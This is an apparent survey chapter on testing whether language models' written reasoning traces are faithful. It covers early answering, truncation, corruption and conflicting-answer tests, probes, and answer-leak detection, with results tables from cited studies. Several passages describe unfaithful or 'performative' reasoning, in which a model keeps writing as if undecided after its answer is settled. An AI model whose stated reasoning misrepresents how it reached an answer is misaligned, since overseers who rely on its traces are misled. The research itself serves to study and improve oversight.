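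A verbaliser could get that text from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. That copy also averaged 64%. They call this route *text inversion*.

The verbaliser may also answer from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained the first model on biographies of invented people, then asked a verbaliser that had never seen the biographies about details such as each person's country. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the details matched what the names suggested, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the details. With invented names and invented details, neither method got any answers right, although the first model had learned the facts.

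They also reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser had learned the invented facts. A verbaliser that reported only what the first model had learned would have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the detail.

Better training seems to help. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalisers on about a million varied examples and tested them on invented people with shuffled details. The training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for openly available models, and accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt contained only the person's name and the verbalisers had never seen the biographies, so text inversion or prior knowledge can't easily explain the improvement. But the verbalisers missed most of the information, since the models under study could answer open-ended questions about these people more than 80% of the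 time.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) notes that text inversion still complicates evaluation. One way to rule it out is to keep the text the same and change only the model's internal state. The LessWrong post *current activation oracles are hard to use* describes such a test, using 54 neutral fragments that a model wrote both when a problem was complete and when a necessary fact was missing. The verbaliser should have answered differently in the two cases, but it gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 fragments. It did better when the researchers slightly steered the model towards talking like a pirate, detecting the change while the output still looked normal to a reader who saw only the text.

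*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more positive result with three versions of the same base model, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. All three processed identical text, but a verbaliser trained only on the base model gave a different answer for each. Text inversion cannot explain these differences, because the text was the same in all three cases.

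## Cutting off the reasoning trace and forcing an answer

The early answering test cuts a reasoning trace short and has the original model, rather than a judge, read what remains and answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the deleted steps may have been unnecessary, but the model may also have reached that answer another way.

### Early answering step by step

Most later work follows the version of this test that Lanham and colleagues set out in 2023.

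1. The model writes a full trace and gives its answer.
2. The experimenter splits the trace into its n sentences.
3. For each k from 0 to n, the experimenter keeps only the first k sentences, called the *prefix*, and asks the model for its single most likely answer without further reasoning. This is the *forced answer*.
4. The experimenter compares each forced answer with the answer the model gave after the full trace, whether or not that answer was correct.

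Plotting the share of matching answers against the share of the trace kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. The usual summary is the area between this curve and the 100% line:

area over the curve = 1 − area under the curve.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each trace has four sentences. With no sentences, 40% of the forced answers match the original answers, and the share rises to 50, 70, 90 and 100% as the sentences are restored one at a time. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of ¼ × (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.80 + 0.95) = 0.70, so the area over it is 0.30. Lanham and colleagues calculated one area for each trace length and averaged them, giving more weight to the more common lengths.

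An area of 0 means that no cut changed an answer, which suggests that the reasoning was *post-hoc*, written after the answer was settled. The area can't reach 1 in practice, because guesses sometimes match the original answer. With five options, a model that guessed at random until it had the fourth sentence would have an area of 0.70.

### The results from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks, sampling 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of today's reasoning models.

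| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Area, early answering | Area, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
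| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Reasoning changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three science tasks with the smallest areas, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The gain in accuracy from reasoning predicted the area poorly. LogiQA had the second-largest area, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point. On HellaSwag, reasoning made the model less accurate but still affected its answers.

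The last column comes from a second test. Another language model rewrote one sentence of the trace to contain a mistake, and the original model then continued from there and answered. In one example problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The altered trace had 20% instead of 24%, so the model arrived at 6% instead of 7.2%. That figure was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%, which was also wrong.

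The areas were larger for mistakes than for cuts on every task, possibly because a model can still give its original answer after a cut, while a mistake pushes it towards a different one. A wrong sentence can therefore mislead a model even if the model didn't need the correct version to reach its answer. Some answers would also have changed without any mistake, because the model sampled a new continuation each time. Regenerating the trace from the same point with the original sentence in place would show how many.

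Two more variants tested whether the benefit of a trace came from something other than its stated content. In one, the researchers replaced the trace with rows of dots up to the same length, to test whether the model only needed the extra computation that more text allows. The dots never raised accuracy, and they slightly lowered it on some tasks. In the other, a language model that could not see the question paraphrased the opening of the trace, and the original model continued from the paraphrase. Accuracy barely changed, so the exact wording probably carried no useful hidden information. The researchers did not paraphrase whole traces, because the last sentences almost always state the answer.

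### Scoring probabilities instead of answers

Comparing answers misses changes in confidence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 after the full trace and 0.60 after a prefix, the forced answer is the same and the test records no effect. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, use a finer score for a cut before sentence i:

score(i) = log p(answer | question, full trace) − log p(answer | question, first i − 1 sentences).

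In this example the score is log(0.95 / 0.60) ≈ 0.46, using natural logarithms. A score near zero means the prefix made the answer about as probable as the full trace did.

Swaroop and colleagues used the truncation score to test a training method meant to make models depend more on their reasoning. The training data came from traces in which replacing a step with an irrelevant fact had made the original answer less probable. On school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B averaged 5.32 with this method and 3.95 when trained only for accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the averages were 0.64 and 0.21. The training never used truncated traces, so the gain extended beyond the kind of edit used in training.

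The gap between mathematics and StrategyQA is harder to interpret, because some of it comes from the format of the answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is only guessing gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.5, so reaching certainty raises the natural log of that probability by only 0.69. Before a model has worked out a numerical answer, the exact number may have a probability of one in a hundred or less, and reaching certainty then adds 4.6 or more. These scores are best compared between models on the same task.

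### Why an unchanged answer is ambiguous

Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, whether or not it first writes three sentences about French history. It may have ignored the sentences, or it may have relied on them when they were there, because the question is so easy that the model would give the same answer either way. The same ambiguity arose with the imagined film-review classifier and the word "wonderful".

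A trace can accurately describe a model's reasoning even if the model didn't need it to reach the answer. The model might carry out the same steps internally, reach its answer, and then write the steps down. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful and that reasoning that affects the answer can be unfaithful. They argue only that there is less reason to trust a trace that had no influence on the answer.

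They also had no independent way to find out how the model really reached its answers, so they could not say how much weight each test deserved or whether they had thought of every way a trace can be unfaithful. They warned that models trained on human feedback may behave differently from models trained only to continue text, which may follow their own earlier words more closely.

If the prompt contains a hint or an answer key, the forced answer can match the full-trace answer at every cut because the model takes the answer from the prompt.

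### The disguised accuracy critique

Easy questions limit the score by simple arithmetic. If a model is right in a share a of cases with reasoning and b without it, then it must be right both times, and so give the same answer, in at least

a + b − 1

of cases. On ARC Easy both accuracies were 96%, so at least 92% of the answers had to match, however the model used its trace. On AQuA the accuracies were 43% and 28%, so the formula sets no minimum. In the table above, the areas shrink almost steadily as accuracy without reasoning rises, with TruthfulQA as the main exception.

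Lanham and colleagues compared models of different sizes using only the most extreme cut, which removes the whole trace. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the sums were easier. The researchers concluded that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

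Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison with three openly available model families, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At first they found a similar pattern, in which very small and very large models changed their answers least. But many of the small models were simply choosing the same letter every time, whatever the question. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and asked again without reasoning. They then calculated

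corrected score = share of answers that match with and without reasoning / share of letters that stay the same after shuffling.

A weak model that always picks A has a corrected score of 1 / 1 = 1. A strong model might give matching answers 90% of the time. If it chooses by content from four options, shuffling them returns its choice to the same letter only a quarter of the time, so its corrected score is 0.9 / 0.25 = 3.6. The correction makes the strong model look far more unfaithful than the weak one, although the weak one looked slightly more unfaithful before.

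With the correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the score across models and tasks (R² = 0.74), compared with 2.5% without it. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the score may largely measure accuracy. They argued that being better at a task does not by itself make a model's reasoning less faithful. A more capable model may have learned the content of the intermediate steps during training and be able to use it without writing it out.

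Some of the 74% may come from the correction itself, which divides by a number that is small for models that choose by content. Those models are usually the accurate ones, so the correction raises their scores. The critique also covers only the comparison between a full trace and none. A complete curve is more informative for hard questions, where the forced answer is often wrong at first and the experimenter can see when it changes. But the arithmetic limit applies to any model and does not depend on the correction.

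Newer models also show this connection. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked four models to solve 100 school mathematics problems with and without written working. DeepSeek-v3.2's two answers differed in 44% of cases, which Mehta counts as faithful reasoning. But the model was right 98% of the time with working, so its direct answer must have been wrong or missing in at least 42 of the 44 cases. This score therefore mostly measures how often the model needs working to solve such problems.

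### Forced answers, probes and a judge on the same prefix

Reasoning models write a long trace in a separate block before answering. To force an answer, the experimenter inserts the marker that ends the block, followed by the opening words of the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared this method with two others, using DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. They used each method to predict the model's final answer from the same prefix of the trace.

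- The forced answer is the option to which the model itself gives the highest probability when it has to stop.
- An *attention probe* reads the model's activations over the whole prefix and learns which positions to weight most heavily.
- A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text of the prefix.

The researchers trained the probe on traces cut at random points. The probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer on new MMLU questions 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A simpler probe that read one position at a time scored 32%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28%, close to chance for four options. This low score suggests that the main probe was reading out an answer already present in the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

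On MMLU, where many questions mainly require recall, both the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the judge's accuracy caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy curves for all three methods started near chance and rose together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model keeps writing as if undecided after its internal state already strongly indicates an answer. They measure this by how much faster the judge's accuracy rises than that of the probe or the forced answer.

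| Model and questions | Judge compared with probe | Judge compared with forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If both curves end near 100%, the difference in their average slopes is roughly the gap between them at the start, so a value of 0.4 means the judge's curve starts about 40 percentage points lower. The contrast between easy and hard questions is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but much weaker for gpt-oss-120b.

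Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces illustrate the difference. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one option stayed over 90% throughout. On a question about Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. At step 38 the model began writing about the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

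The comparison depends on how the judge reached its predictions. It saw the question and the options as well as the prefix, so it could have solved the question and predicted that the model would get it right. It was instructed not to do this, to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, to look for phrases that favour or reject an option, and to reply "N/A" when in doubt.

The instruction couldn't remove Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge, but it clearly had some effect. The model could presumably have answered many of the MMLU questions by itself, yet its early predictions were far less accurate than the probe's. Its knowledge may still have influenced borderline cases, for instance by leading it to mistake a vague remark in favour of the correct option for a decision. That would have raised the judge's accuracy and made the reasoning seem less performative. The advice to reply "N/A" has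 the opposite effect, because the probe and the forced answer always name an option and are sometimes right by luck.

Giving the judge the same instructions and question without the trace would show how much it can predict from the question alone. Showing it the trace without the question and options would test whether the text itself reveals a choice. Without such controls, the gap is best read as the delay before the trace openly points to an answer. A reader who was allowed to reason about the question might have inferred the answer much earlier.

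Easy questions are a problem for the probe and the forced answers too. In DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict the final answer better than chance while the model was still reading the question. It may have been detecting the answer the model would give without any reasoning, which on an easy question is usually also the final one. The experiments with BERT showed that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from it.

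Forcing an answer can also make a model look less settled than it is, because the interruption itself can change the answer. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, the forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the trace, while the probe's accuracy did not fall in the same way. The researchers suggest that an abrupt stop puts these models in an unfamiliar situation, where they may produce an answer that fits the current calculation instead of the answer they were heading for.

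### When answers stop changing

Forcing an answer after every sentence shows how the model's answer changes as it reasons, and the answer can reasonably be said to settle at the last change. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its answer in only 32% of queries and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Both figures vary widely between tasks.

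| Task for Qwen3-4B | Queries where the answer changed at least once | Average tokens after the last change | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41% | 555 | 36% |
| Numerical answers | 81% | 847 | 43% |
| Writing a search query | 47% | 148 | 65% |
| Choosing a tool | 2% | 647 | 41% |

The table counts every change of answer, which gives an average of about 550 tokens over the four tasks. The figure of 760 matches a smoothed version of the data, in which a new answer counts only if it persists for several sentences. Brief flips are common, with two per trace on multiple-choice questions and more than three on numerical ones. Ignoring a late flip moves the last change earlier, so the number of seemingly unnecessary tokens depends on how the experimenter treats unstable answers.

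The ambiguity is greatest in the tool task, where Qwen3-4B almost always chose the same tool with no reasoning as with a full trace. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or the choice may have been obvious without it. On harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and competition mathematics, Datta and colleagues found that answers changed more often, but 32 to 67% of the tokens still came after the last change.

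Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dealt with easy questions by excluding them. They kept only traces where the model was wrong without reasoning and where the full trace raised its confidence by at least 0.5. After each sentence i they forced an answer and recorded the probability p(i) of the model's top choice. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase,

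Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1).

The increase was usually abrupt. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. On average, gemma-4-26B reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of its tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. This seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond in *Reasoning Theater*, but excluding questions that a model can answer without reasoning also removes most of the easy questions.

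Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often settled on other answers and then rejected them. Traces with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those without (688 tokens versus 306 on competition mathematics). When the model retried a problem, it tended to make the same guesses. This is good evidence that the early part of the trace contributes to the answer.

To test the part after the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5. When they altered 20% of the numbers in a prefix ending at the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs. When they left that prefix intact and altered 20% of the numbers after it, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they altered half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 27% of runs if the changes were in the prefix and 72% if they came after it.

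Altering the later part was the milder condition, because it left all the earlier working in place for the model to use. The boundary may often be the sentence where the trace first states its result. In that case, altering numbers up to the boundary can corrupt the stated answer, and the model may simply copy the corrupted version. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary still changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that part of the text.

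Scalena and colleagues describe the text after the boundary as *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. They caution, however, that asking for an answer pushes a model to commit when it might have kept reasoning. The later text may also serve purposes that the test can't detect, they note, such as adjusting the model's confidence or preparing for a follow-up question.

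The last change is also visible only in hindsight. A proofreader's final reading is worth doing even if it finds no errors, because it could have found one. In the Python example, stopping when the probe first reached 90% would have produced the wrong answer. A fairer test would stop the model by a rule that uses only what is known at the time, and measure how many answers become wrong.

Three teams used probes to decide when to stop a model's reasoning early. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per query on Qwen3-4B, with an accuracy loss of less than 2%. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, Boppana and colleagues saved 68% of the tokens while keeping 97% of the original accuracy. On competition mathematics, Scalena and colleagues saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy by stopping at the first sign that the model had committed to an answer. Waiting for five such signs in a row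 saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. Much of the later text is therefore unnecessary for getting a correct answer, but some of it does correct mistakes.

### Truncation by accident

A trace can also end early because the experimenter limited the output length. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked the reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model usually recommended walking. To test whether a reasoning trace would prevent the mistake, Jo ran the question 105 times with reasoning and 105 times without, under five different sets of instructions.

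The first run had a limit of 1,024 tokens. With reasoning, the model recommended walking, the wrong answer, in 45 to 95% of responses, depending on the instructions, so reasoning appeared to help. But 35 of the responses with reasoning contained no recommendation, and in 31 of them the limit had cut off the trace before the model could answer. The error rate was the share of all responses that gave the wrong answer, so each missing answer lowered it. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, no response was cut off, the error rate was 85 to 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. An unusual number of answers had been missing in the first run, and Jo discovered the problem by reading those responses.

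In early answering, accidental truncation could also make reasoning look more influential than it is. Mehta also limited written solutions to 1,024 tokens and direct answers to 50. If the scoring program found no clearly marked answer, it took the last number in the text. In a solution cut off halfway, that number would be an intermediate result, which would usually differ from the direct answer and so count as evidence that the reasoning mattered. Something like this may explain why Claude Opus 4.5's faithfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.89 when Mehta sampled five solutions per problem instead of one. The model wrote each solution separately and Mehta scored them separately, so the number of solutions should have made little difference to the average.

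## Answer statements left inside the trace

Early answering removes the end of a reasoning trace. A *corruption test* keeps the whole trace but puts errors into some of its steps. The experimenter gives a model the question and the damaged trace, asks for the answer, and compares accuracy with and without the damage:

importance of a step = accuracy with the intact trace − accuracy with that step corrupted.

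A large drop suggests that the model needs the step. But many worked solutions end by stating the answer, and a model that copies the last line will seem to depend only on the end of the trace.

### Corrupting one third at a time

Garcia tested this with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. A program divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". This left the sentences grammatical but made the mathematics wrong. Garcia then repeated the test after replacing the closing line, such as "The answer is 24", with a sentence that contains no answer. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters.

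| What the model reads | With the answer line | Without the answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Question and intact solution | 97% | 96% |
| First third corrupted | 98% | 94% |
| Middle third corrupted | 97% | 90% |
| Last third corrupted | 21% | 92% |
| Question only | 6% | 6% |

When the answer line is left in the trace, errors in the last third cause a drop of 76 percentage points, and errors elsewhere cause none. When the line is removed, errors in the last third cause a drop of 4 points, and errors in the middle cause the largest drop, 6 points. Garcia presents this as a comparison on 300 matched problems, although the detailed results give the 76-point drop for a set of 100. The gap between 76 and 4 points is too wide for this discrepancy to change the conclusion.

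Adding one to every number in the last third of the trace turns "The answer is 24" into "The answer is 25". A model that copies this line gets the problem wrong even if it could have worked out 24 from the earlier steps. In this format, the test therefore mainly detects where the solution states its answer.

Garcia also generated 60 problems whose solutions give the quantities at the start and do not restate the answer at the end. On these, Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, scored 80% with intact solutions, 3% with errors in the first third, and 70% with errors in the last third. In another run, adding a correct answer line to the same solutions raised accuracy from 17% to 57%, and adding a wrong one lowered it to zero. Garcia concludes that models are always most sensitive to errors where the answer text appears. The Phi-3-mini result doesn't quite fit that conclusion, because the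 first third of these solutions contains the quantities for the calculation, not the answer. It better supports the idea that a corruption test can find steps a model depends on when there is no answer line to copy.

Deleting the answer line raises the same problem as greying out part of a picture, because the replacement may have its own effects. When the replacement was "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of its answer in 94 of 100 cases. With "The calculation above gives the result.", it solved 27% of the problems, compared with 61% when the answer line was left in. Among the 76 problems it solved both with and without the answer line, errors in the last third of the trace lowered accuracy by 97 points with the line and 11 points without it.

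Garcia attributes the fall from 61% to 27% to the loss of the answer. Another experiment suggests that the replacement sentence also contributed. In that experiment, the same model read the solutions without their last step and with a wrong answer in a header above the question. It still solved 94% of the problems, so it could evidently get the answer from the remaining steps.

### Correct steps with a wrong last line

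Garcia combined correct and corrupted steps with correct and wrong answer lines to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the answer line. Qwen 2.5-3B had the following accuracy on 300 problems in each condition.

| Steps | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted | 95% | 2% |

The steps matter, since correct ones raise accuracy from 2% to 40% when the line is wrong, but the line matters more. Qwen3-8B, a newer and larger model, gave almost the same four figures.

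The *conflicting-answer test* combines correct steps with a line that states a wrong answer. A model should ignore the line if it relies on the steps, and repeat the wrong number if it copies the line. Garcia used a plain and a stronger version of the line, and the choice of version affects the result.

| Model | Version of the wrong line | Repeated the wrong answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
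| Qwen 2.5-3B | Stronger | 63% | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Stronger | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Stronger | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Plain | 59% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Plain | 6% | 93% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | Plain | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Plain | 1% | 94% |

Garcia gives a range of 63 to 100% for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but Phi-3-mini repeated the wrong answer in only 47% of cases, though it was also right only a third of the time when the whole solution was correct. The 100% figure, for Qwen 2.5-7B, ignores minus signs. The model often wrote −260 where the line had 260. Under strict matching the rate is 30%, and the model's accuracy is zero either way.

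Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family repeat the wrong answer less often, but size isn't the only factor. On the problems with the stronger wrong line, Qwen3-14B repeated the wrong answer in 48% of cases, compared with 17.5% for the older Qwen 2.5-14B. Training a model to follow instructions does not seem to cause the problem, since a version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training repeated the plain wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the trained version. It also makes little difference whether the model wrote the steps itself. When Qwen 2.5-3B read 147 of its own correct solutions with a wrong line at the end, it repeated the wrong answer in 69% of cases.

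A stated answer has the most influence just before the model begins its own answer, which is where standard worked solutions put it. In the experiment with the header, Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer in 2% of cases, compared with 59% when the same kind of statement came last. In a larger comparison of 500 problems, the rates were 5% when the statement was at the start of the solution, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end.

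### A protocol for corruption tests

Garcia proposes three requirements for any study that uses corruption to find important steps.

1. Measure accuracy on the question alone, and go on only if the trace improves it by a statistically significant amount.
2. Record where the traces state their answers, and treat a fixed position as a possible source of error.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

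If the traces have a fixed answer line, the experimenter should repeat all three corruptions with that line removed. If a different region is then the most sensitive, the original result came from where the answer was placed.

The first requirement excludes some of Garcia's own data. On the 60 synthetic problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 18% with the solution and 8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample this small. Given the trouble with replacement sentences, a further check would be to try several of them on undamaged traces before corrupting anything.

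Meeting all three requirements doesn't guarantee an informative result. With the answer line removed and the rest of the solution intact, Qwen 2.5-32B solved every problem, compared with 30% from the question alone, so it was using the solution. Yet corrupting any one third of the solution lowered its accuracy by at most 2 points. As in early answering, a small drop is ambiguous, because the model may have corrected the errors or worked out the missing part from the other two thirds.

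Garcia describes the GSM8K experiment as a re-run of the mistake test by Lanham and colleagues. In the original test, however, the model rewrote everything after the mistake, so there was no old answer line to copy. The copying confound applies to tests that leave the rest of the trace in place.

### A study in which answer statements hardly mattered

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They had one model write a trace, then presented it to a second model, sometimes a copy of the first, as that model's own earlier response and asked for the final answer. They tested eight pairings of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, with 1,500 questions per condition.

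They then deleted every sentence that stated an answer, such as "therefore the answer is C", which removed 3 to 11% of the words. For the pairing they examined in detail, accuracy did not change significantly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, it changed by about half a point.

Next, they replaced words in the trace that also appeared in the correct option with words from a randomly chosen wrong option. This lowered accuracy, but the reader chose that wrong option in only 6 to 8% of cases.

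| | Garcia | Wang and Wei |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly Qwen 2.5, Qwen3, Phi and Mistral, with 3 to 32 billion parameters | Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 |
| Main task | School mathematics with numerical answers | Multiple-choice questions |
| Accuracy without a trace | 0 to 30% | 28 to 86% on MMLU-Pro and MedQA |
| How the text points to a wrong answer | A false statement in the last line | Words from a wrong option throughout the text |
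| Wrong answer chosen | 1 to 100%, depending on the model | 6 to 8% |

The two studies had largely similar results when the answer line was deleted. Qwen 2.5-3B solved 96% of the GSM8K problems without the line and 97% with it, so it didn't need the line either. As in the mistake test, a wrong line can still mislead the model even if the model didn't need that line.

The real disagreement is about wrong answers, where the edits are quite different. Garcia put a single clear statement where it has the most influence. The word swap scatters unrelated terms through the text but leaves the correct option's letter in place if the trace names it. A reader that ignores the swapped words may therefore be following another statement of the answer.

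Differences in the models and questions may also explain some of the gap, since models that can answer most questions unaided can more easily reject a wrong suggestion. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5-32B repeated the wrong line in only one of the 70 GSM8K problems it could not solve from the question alone. Newer models aren't necessarily resistant either, since Qwen3-8B repeated the wrong answer 73% of the time. Adding a false last line to the traces of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 would show whether the models or the edits cause the gap.

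Wang and Wei offer another argument against copying. They removed more and more text from the end of each trace and found that accuracy fell almost in a straight line. If a final conclusion supplied most of the benefit, they reason, accuracy should drop sharply when the cut reaches it. But the straight line is an average over many traces, and Scalena and colleagues found that confidence in a single trace usually jumps at one sentence. If that sentence were equally likely to fall anywhere in the trace, the average would still be a straight line. To tell a gradual decline within each trace from sudden jumps at different points, one has to find where each trace first gives its answer.

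### Finding the first statement of the answer

Researchers have had to remove answer statements in studies that give one model's partial trace to another. Otherwise, the second model could answer correctly by copying the result instead of continuing the reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues gave traces from three reasoning models to four weaker ones. They divided each trace into ten segments and, after each segment, either forced the weaker model to answer immediately or let it continue reasoning first. The leak is the first segment that states the correct answer. To find it, they used exact matching for AIME, an American mathematics competition, and a DeepSeek model for MMLU-Pro and for ZebraLogic, a set of puzzles about who lives in which house. They gave the DeepSeek model all ten segments and the correct answer. If a statement of the answer ran across two segments, they counted the later one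 as the leak.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) scored 12 reasoning models by how much their partial traces help much weaker models. The score is the weaker models' average accuracy over prefixes of every length, so a trace that states its answer early could score high without explaining anything. To find these statements in traces for MATH, a set of competition problems, the researchers used a detector that searched for the correct answer in a box or after phrases such as "the answer is", though about a tenth of its matches were the bare answer in a sentence. For GPQA's science questions and logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, a Gemma 4 model judged the traces one sentence at a time.

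| Dataset | Detector | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | Search for the correct number | Not reported |
| MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic | DeepSeek, reading the whole trace | 50 of 50 cases on each |
| MATH | Text patterns | F1 of 0.82 on 100 sentences |
| GPQA | Gemma 4, reading single sentences | F1 of 0.75 on 37 sentences |
| LSAT | Gemma 4, reading single sentences | F1 of 0.70 on 68 sentences |

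The F1 score combines precision, the share of detected statements that are real, with recall, the share of real statements that the detector finds. On MATH, precision was 0.92 and recall was 0.74, so the patterns missed about a quarter of the answer statements. The perfect agreement on MMLU-Pro and ZebraLogic comes from an easier task, in which the detector was given the answer and the full context and had to choose among ten segments. Finding no errors in 50 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

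### Results before and after the leak

On AIME, the weaker model's forced answers depended heavily on the leak. Among problems it eventually got right, its first correct forced answer came at or after the leak in 94.5% of cases. When it could continue reasoning, its first correct answer came before the leak in 88.1% of cases. The same partial trace can therefore look useless or very helpful, depending on whether the model reading it can keep reasoning.

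Both AIME figures have some error because exact matching can date the leak too early. A number such as 12 may appear in a calculation long before the trace offers it as the answer. This would raise the share of forced answers that seem to follow the leak and lower the share of free ones that seem to precede it. Segment size is another limitation. A tenth of a long trace can contain both the decisive calculation and the statement of its result, so the 94.5% figure doesn't establish which one the reader used.

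On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the leak. Cheng and colleagues attribute much of this to the readers' own knowledge.

The researchers also examined 494 AIME prefixes that stated no answer but helped a weaker model, after further reasoning, solve a problem it had failed alone. A language model classified 235 as mainly setting up an approach, 234 as containing part of the derivation and 25 as mixed or unclear. The researchers agreed with 42 of the 50 labels they checked. Partial traces can evidently convey useful reasoning, but forced answers on AIME show very little of it.

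Roytburg and colleagues recalculated their scores without the prefixes in which the detector had found the answer. The answer usually appeared late, at a median of 87 to 89% of the way through the trace, but in 10 to 16% of traces it appeared in the first half. The table gives the correlation between the new and original rankings of the 12 models.

| Dataset | Without leaking prefixes | First half of every trace only |
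|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPQA | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| LSAT | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The overall ranking stayed mostly the same, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH, from second to ninth on GPQA and from first to fourth on the LSAT questions. On GPQA, half of the models moved by at least three places.

Copying may not explain all of this change. Leaking prefixes tend to be long, so dropping them also removes the prefixes with the most reasoning, and it removes more of them for a model that states its answers early. Another model, QwQ-32B, rose from 0.528 to 0.554 on MATH when the leaking prefixes were dropped. Removing a source of help should not raise a score, so the mix of remaining prefixes must have changed too. Using the first half of every trace treats all the models alike, though 5 to 10% of those prefixes still contained a stated answer.

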